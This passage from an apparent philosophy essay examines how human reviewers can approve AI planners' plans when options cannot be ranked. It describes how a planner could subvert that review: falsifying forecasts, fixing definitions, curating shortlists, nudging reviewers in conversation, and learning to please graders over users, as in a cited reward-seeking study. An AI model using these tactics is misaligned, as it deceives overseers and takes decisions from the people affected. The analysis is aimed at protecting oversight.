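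This does not reliably detect unranked options, because a model's rankings can also conflict when it is ignorant. The model with almost five rankings for moral dilemmas had about four for the half-lives of atoms, where there is always a correct answer. The models also had to choose one item every time, so they could not say that neither was better.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined a model's internal activity instead. When the model processed a dilemma, the two conflicting moral concerns contributed about equally to the part of that activity that the study could link to them, which suggests that the model had represented the conflict without yet resolving it. This is some evidence against Wang's picture of models that merely play a role. But a model can represent two considerations without weighing them, and none of these experiments improved one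 option slightly to see whether the model would still decline to rank the pair.

### Changing one's mind

Even an AI that recognised an unranked pair would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice here means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, which for people can involve changing their priorities. An AI could easily pick a world at random or adopt a weight of 0.6. But Wang argues that no known technology lets it revise its own objectives as people do, because humans still define the higher-level rules for how self-modifying systems change.

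Wang does not conclude that we should build such an AI. If it could change its own goals, they might drift from ours and become harder to interpret, and perhaps people should keep some trade-offs for themselves. But there are also reasons in favor. A self-driving car cannot stop to consult anyone, and a random choice makes it harder to hold an AI accountable, if it can be accountable at all.

Chang would have the machine stop and wait for a human decision, which is practical here because the choice between the two worlds is not urgent. The reviewer would also seem to gain nothing if the planner resolved the choice itself, because revising its priorities until it preferred the Linked World would not make that world any better.

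## Which kinds threaten human review

A planner that hands an unranked choice back to a human protects people only if the human's approval can still do something useful. Approval can block bad plans, pick the best of several good ones, and let people rather than the planner decide how they will live. A reviewer who rejects a disastrous plan and then tosses a coin between two good ones has blocked a bad plan but has not found the best one, and hardly anyone would say that a human chose between the last two.

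How well approval does each job depends on why the reviewer cannot rank the plans.

| Kind | Blocking bad plans | Choosing the best plan | Keeping the decision human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Fails if the planner misleads the reviewer | Fails if the planner misleads the reviewer | The planner can decide through what it reports |
| Vagueness | Works for clearly bad plans | Depends on the definitions | Whoever fixes the definitions can decide |
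| Incomparability | Works for plans that are bad in every respect | There may be no best plan | Whoever selects the plans can decide |
| Parity | Works for plans worse than every reasonable alternative | There may be no best plan | Whoever selects the plans can decide |

### Forecasts and definitions

In the earlier example about friendship, suppose the planner's own forecast gives friendship a 20% chance of surviving, but it reports 80%. The reviewer expects the Linked World to score 80 and approves it over the Separate World, which scores 70. Under the planner's real forecast, the Linked World's expected score is 50, so the false report leads the reviewer to choose a world expected to score 20 points less. A planner could get a terrible plan approved in the same way, because a reviewer can't reject a plan over a disaster they don't know about.

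Ignorance is therefore the most dangerous of the four kinds, but it is also the one other people can do the most to reduce. A rival planner can dispute a forecast, a trial can show that it is wrong, and residents can eventually report whether they have friends.

Someone who exploits vague words is harder to expose. Even if everyone agrees on the facts and gives autonomy a weight of 0.5, the Linked World ranks above the Separate World only if its residents count as friends. Whoever defines "friend" therefore decides which world ranks higher, even if the reviewer signs the approval.

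*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a real dispute of this kind about the word "safe". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system, by comparing members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The system produced false matches, 40% of them for people of colour, and the ACLU concluded that it was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommended for high-risk tasks.

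Part of this dispute was about facts, since the ACLU had not explained in detail how it built its database. But the two sides could have agreed on the number of false matches at every threshold and still disagreed about safety, because Amazon judged the system by the settings it had worked out with its customers, while the ACLU judged it by what might happen to anyone it misidentified. Dobbe and colleagues think people can resolve such a dispute only by giving one definition of safety priority or holding everyone to a consistent outside standard.

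"Approval" can become vague too. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines an AI assistant that always asks before it acts, but has such rapport with its users that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. They have consented if consent means saying yes, but perhaps not if it requires a decision free from manipulation. If a reviewer has worked with the same planner for years, their signature might likewise be a borderline case of human approval.

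### Choosing which plans to present

Even a reviewer who knows all the facts and has settled every definition may face plans that are incomparable or on a par. Approving one of them shows at most that it is acceptable, not that it is better than the others.

This gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the shortlist. Suppose a planner has found 100 good plans, no two of which the reviewer could rank, and submits two. The planner has then rejected 98 plans, and the reviewer will reject only one. If half of the 100 would link people's minds and both plans on the shortlist do, people will end up linked whichever one the reviewer approves. When people can rank plans, a critic can expose a bad shortlist by producing a better plan that the planner left out. A critic can't do that here, because the reviewer couldn't rank any of the omitted plans above the two on the shortlist.

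As Spizzirri points out, an AI that keeps a set of unranked options must still select one when it acts. It can use hidden weights, select arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which Spizzirri thinks will not scale. A planner faces the same problem when it reduces 100 plans to two. The reviewer could ask for the two most different plans, or have an outsider draw some at random from the full list. In Drexler's open agency, several AI systems propose rival plans, but this helps only if the systems do not all favour the same sort of future.

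The reviewer can still recognise and reject a terrible plan without knowing the correct weight, or whether there is one. A world that scores 2 for autonomy and 1 for connection totals at most 1.7 at any weight from 0.4 to 0.7, while the Separate World and the Linked World always total at least 5.5. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about fairness in hiring. Giving all the jobs to men is obviously wrong, even though there may be no obviously correct definition of a fair procedure.

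Lopsided plans are harder to block. A world that scores 1 for autonomy and a perfect 10 for connection has a total between 3.7 and 6.4, so the reviewer cannot rank it against the Separate World, even though people in the lopsided world control almost nothing in their lives. A reviewer could guard against this by setting a minimum score for each value, such as 3, and rejecting any plan that scores below that on either. This requires honest scores but no exchange rate between the two values.

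### Influence on the reviewer

A planner can also sway the reviewer in conversation. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng, Aron and colleagues (2025) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and they could change the division after talking to the chatbot. On average, participants given a slanted chatbot moved towards its slant, even when it opposed their own party's views.

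Dividing a budget resembles the reviewer's task, because the facts alone do not determine how much schools matter compared with veterans. The experiment measured people's answers soon after a short conversation, so the effect might fade, but even a temporary effect could matter because a reviewer has to approve a plan only once.

Training may also push planners towards pleasing reviewers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. If developers reward a planner whenever reviewers approve its plans, it may learn to write plans that win approval, whether or not they are good.

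A planner that misleads an ignorant reviewer risks being found out when its forecasts fail. If two futures are on a par, however, the planner could steer the reviewer towards either one without saying anything false. Neither future is worse than the other, so nobody would find a mistake afterwards, even though the planner would have made the decision instead of the human reviewer.

### Recording preferences that people do not have

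A planner's estimate of what people value may be distorted before the reviewer sees any plan. Developers often train AI systems on pairwise comparisons, in which a person must pick the better of two options. If an undecided reviewer picks the Linked World, the system records a preference for it. A model that assumes a single weight on autonomy will treat this as evidence that the weight is below 5/9, although the reviewer had no such view.

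*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting family. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent when there is little evidence for either option, as in deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The person is in conflict when there is strong and roughly equal evidence for both, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. If the person is forced to choose, the answer looks the same as a real preference in either case.

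Such indecision seems to be common. Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in at least one choice, and eight did so in at least two.

To measure how much forced answers matter, Flanigan and Si simulated people whose true priorities they knew. A learning system had each simulated person compare candidates for a scarce good, and treated every answer as a slightly noisy report of a preference. It then used what it had learned to choose among five candidates. The table gives its losses as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst choices.

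| What the simulated person did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The system did well in typical cases but could do badly in a few. This does not reassure a reviewer, who has no reason to assume that a plan for an unprecedented world is typical.

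The system learned people's priorities much more accurately when they could say they were undecided. In one set of simulations with moderate indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 when people always had to pick a side, even though the system had a correct model of how they did so, and 0.34 when the system threw away the undecided answers. People did not need to say whether they were indifferent or in conflict.

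These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say "undecided" to save effort. They also had true weights for the system to learn. If two worlds are incomparable or on a par, there may be no such weights, and if the system wrongly recorded a preference, asking more questions would not correct the error.

Asking about one case at a time can also hide what a person cares about most. In Flanigan and Si's example, someone wants two people to receive equal shares but slightly favours one of them, a relative. When asked who should get a single item, this person can't tell which choice would make the shares equal without knowing who gets the rest, so they choose the relative every time. The system infers that they care only about the relative and gives the relative everything. A reviewer who wanted half of all communities to be linked and half to stay separate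 would have the same difficulty if the planner submitted one community's plan at a time.

Forced answers could give an AI a reason to bypass review. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a game in which an AI can act at once, defer to a human or do nothing. They suppose that a rational person with two competing goals, when forced to choose, weights the goals slightly differently each time. For example, a reviewer who weighted one goal at 0.5 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday would choose the Linked World and then the Separate World. The AI would treat the reversal as an error. If it were also certain what the person wanted, deferring would never be its best move. But if the person could say that the options were incomparable, deferring would be at least as good as any other move.

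### Three rules for unranked plans

Suppose life at present scores 6 for both autonomy and connection, so its total is 6 at every weight. The Separate World's total ranges from 5.6 to 6.8 and the Linked World's from 5.5 to 7.0, so the reviewer cannot rank either against the present.

A permissive reviewer could approve any plan that is not worse than the present. This reviewer would approve both worlds, but each approved world then becomes the present with which the reviewer compares the next plan.

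| World | Autonomy | Connection | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| After plan 1 | 3 | 8.5 | 6.30 | 4.65 |
| After plan 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 5.00 | 5.75 |
| After plan 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 5.30 | 3.65 |
| After plan 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.70 | 4.60 |
| After plan 5 | 1 | 6 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

Each world ranks above the one before it at one end of the range and below it at the other, so the rule permits all five plans. People end up with a sixth of their original autonomy and no more connection than they started with. The loss in the earlier example of two swaps was small, but a planner that selects the plans can make it much larger, even if all its forecasts are true. The reviewer can limit the loss by also comparing each plan with the original world, which would have stopped plan 2.

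A cautious reviewer could instead approve only plans they can tell are better than the present, and so reject both the Separate World and the Linked World. But the Separate World beats the present at every weight above 0.5, and the Linked World does so at every weight below 0.6, so at least one of them is an improvement whatever the weight. If one weight is correct, or if "important" is vague, the reviewer has turned down a world better than the present, though they may not know which. If every weight is permissible, neither plan is better than the present and rejecting both is not a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues' game can produce a similar standstill, because the AI takes no action when its options are incomparable.

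The cautious rule still allows some progress. For example, the compromise world that scored 7.5 and 7 beats the present at every weight. The rule also makes sense for plans that nobody can undo, since people can usually approve a rejected plan later. But the present may get worse. If both of its scores fell to 5.5, the Separate World would beat it at every weight, so the reviewer would approve the plan only after people had lost something.

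Under a third rule, the planner goes ahead with plans that are clearly better, drops those that are clearly worse, and returns unranked cases to people. If all scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely, about 19% of randomly chosen pairs of worlds are unranked at weights from 0.4 to 0.7. The share would probably be higher among a planner's best plans, because once it has discarded the poor ones, those with more autonomy tend to have less connection. People could review the unranked cases for a few momentous plans but not for thousands of small decisions a day. The planner would also have to overcome Wang's Identification Problem and recognise which pairs are unranked.

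### Chang's proposal

Chang's *Human in the Loop!* defends a version of this third rule. Chang thinks it is too late to limit AI to informing human decisions, as some technologists want, since banks' algorithms already determine who qualifies for a mortgage. Designers can keep people involved by, for example, requiring a human to launch a weapon or letting one abort an attack. Chang proposes that machines should also recognise when options are on a par.

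In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, Chang says the machine should then present the choice to people, who can commit to one option or drift into it. Current systems instead force a ranking, which Chang thinks distorts human values. The interviewer suggests that this might do little harm if the machine still handles the easy cases well. Chang responds by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who steer their child into medicine. Medicine may be a good career, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang also argued in 2025 that the person has to make the commitment, so it is not enough for a machine to predict what they would commit to.

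*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang to build such systems. In recruitment, the system would flag candidates who are on a par, and a hiring committee would clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would settle the case and help shape the algorithm for later ones. The project was planned to last a year and uses simplified models, so it will not show whether the approach works for plans about how everyone should live.

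Reusing the committee's answer could also undermine the purpose of asking. On Chang's theory, a commitment does not bind the person's later choices. If the system stores a committee's commitment as a rule, it may rank the next pair of similar candidates without asking, and a new committee would lose the chance to commit differently. A planner that used reviewers' commitments to rank futures would need to keep asking, or at least tell later reviewers whose commitment it was applying.

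Goodman had drawn a starker conclusion from Chang's theory in 2021, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number, and Goodman argues that no such number can represent options that are on a par. The main example is an algorithm meant to recommend job candidates fairly. Fairness might require that men and women have the same chance of a recommendation, or that the algorithm's errors are equally common for both. Researchers have shown that several such conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

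The mathematical result shows only that designers have to give something up. One definition might still be better than another for hiring, or it might be unsettled which is better. An algorithm could also select a definition. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) describes the problem more accurately. It would be easy to build an algorithm that told people what to do in a hard choice, but by following it they would give up the power to shape who they are.

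### Whether the machine may toss a coin

Chang thinks machines need to recognise parity in particular because it calls for a different response. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that choosing arbitrarily is always "intrinsically" permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never when options are on a par. "Intrinsically" means because of how the options relate to each other, rather than because of side benefits such as saving time. If this is right, a planner could toss a coin in most unranked cases and consult people only about parity.

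The claim about uncertainty is the least plausible. Chang compares uncertain options to two black boxes, but a reviewer usually knows something about what is inside. If friendship has only a 20% chance of surviving in the Linked World, for example, the Separate World has the higher expected score and tossing a coin would be a mistake. Even when the chooser knows nothing about either box, one may contain the better prize. A coin toss is then reasonable because of the chooser's ignorance, not because of how the prizes relate to each other.

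In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang reasons that incomparable options fall outside rational choice, so people may select one at random. This is hard to reconcile with Chang's own comparativism, and Chang had criticised maximalists for similar reasoning. If reasons don't support taking either of two incomparable worlds, a coin toss doesn't justify taking one. Perhaps Chang means only that no reason forbids the toss, but people affected by the plan could fairly ask for a stronger justification.

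When a vague concept makes the ranking indeterminate, Chang thinks the chooser may arbitrarily make the concept more precise. Doing so can at most settle how people use a word, not how much autonomy matters (see the earlier dispute about stipulation). Broome would deny that either choice is definitely permissible.

Chang's ban on coin tosses under parity is too strict. Chang allows people to drift into one of two careers, and if that is rational, it is hard to see why letting a coin decide is not. Chang could reply that tossing a coin wrongly treats the options as interchangeable. But people can toss a coin while fully appreciating how the options differ, and drifting does not express that difference any better.

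A planner that followed Chang's rule would choose at random in just those cases where more facts or a public discussion of definitions might help. It would also have to tell parity apart from the other kinds, which even careful people cannot reliably do. A safer planner would return every important unranked case to people, along with its best guess about why it could not rank the options.

### Whose commitment counts

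A hiring committee has the authority to decide whom its organisation hires, but it is less clear who has the authority to commit humanity to the Linked World. Chang's comparison with parents applies to human reviewers as well as machines, because a reviewer who commits everyone to ending loneliness also decides what kind of people others will become.

Kozlovski extends commitment to groups, asking whether "we as a society" prioritise the worst off, but does not explain how millions of people could make a single commitment. Suppose 60% of people commit to ending loneliness and 40% to keeping their ideas and decisions their own. Neither group has necessarily made a mistake, just as two reviewers can commit differently without either being mistaken. A vote would decide which plan goes ahead, but would not show that the plan was better for the minority.

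Dobbe and colleagues accept that choices made for many people are political. They use Chang's theory to notice where AI developers face hard choices, without claiming that it is better than rival theories, and they propose that people should be able to dissent while a system is being designed, trained and used. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, argues that the plurality of values casts doubt on whether an AI could find the right action by optimising any function. He lists pluralism, processes and participation as features of a better ethics for AI. If no calculation identifies the right plan, it matters more who takes part in the decision and whether they can object.

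Early participation would also weaken the planner's control over the shortlist. Before the reviewer has to choose between two worlds that each suit only one group, the 40% could ask for a plan in which people share memories only when they want to. If no such plan is possible, a lottery that gives the Separate World a 40% chance might be fairer than a vote the minority is certain to lose. Chang could accept such a lottery, because the reason for it is fairness between people rather than how the two worlds compare.

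Some people might prefer that no human had to make such a decision. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that it is sometimes welcome when autonomous machines leave no one clearly responsible. That is easier to accept when every option is dreadful and whoever chooses must live with the guilt. But both of these worlds are good, and people who left the choice to a machine would avoid the burden of deciding but lose a say in how they live.

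Children born in the Linked World could not take part in any of these procedures. They may later want to commit to something other than what the reviewer chose, and they can do so only if the approved plan lets people disconnect and still have somewhere to live on their own.
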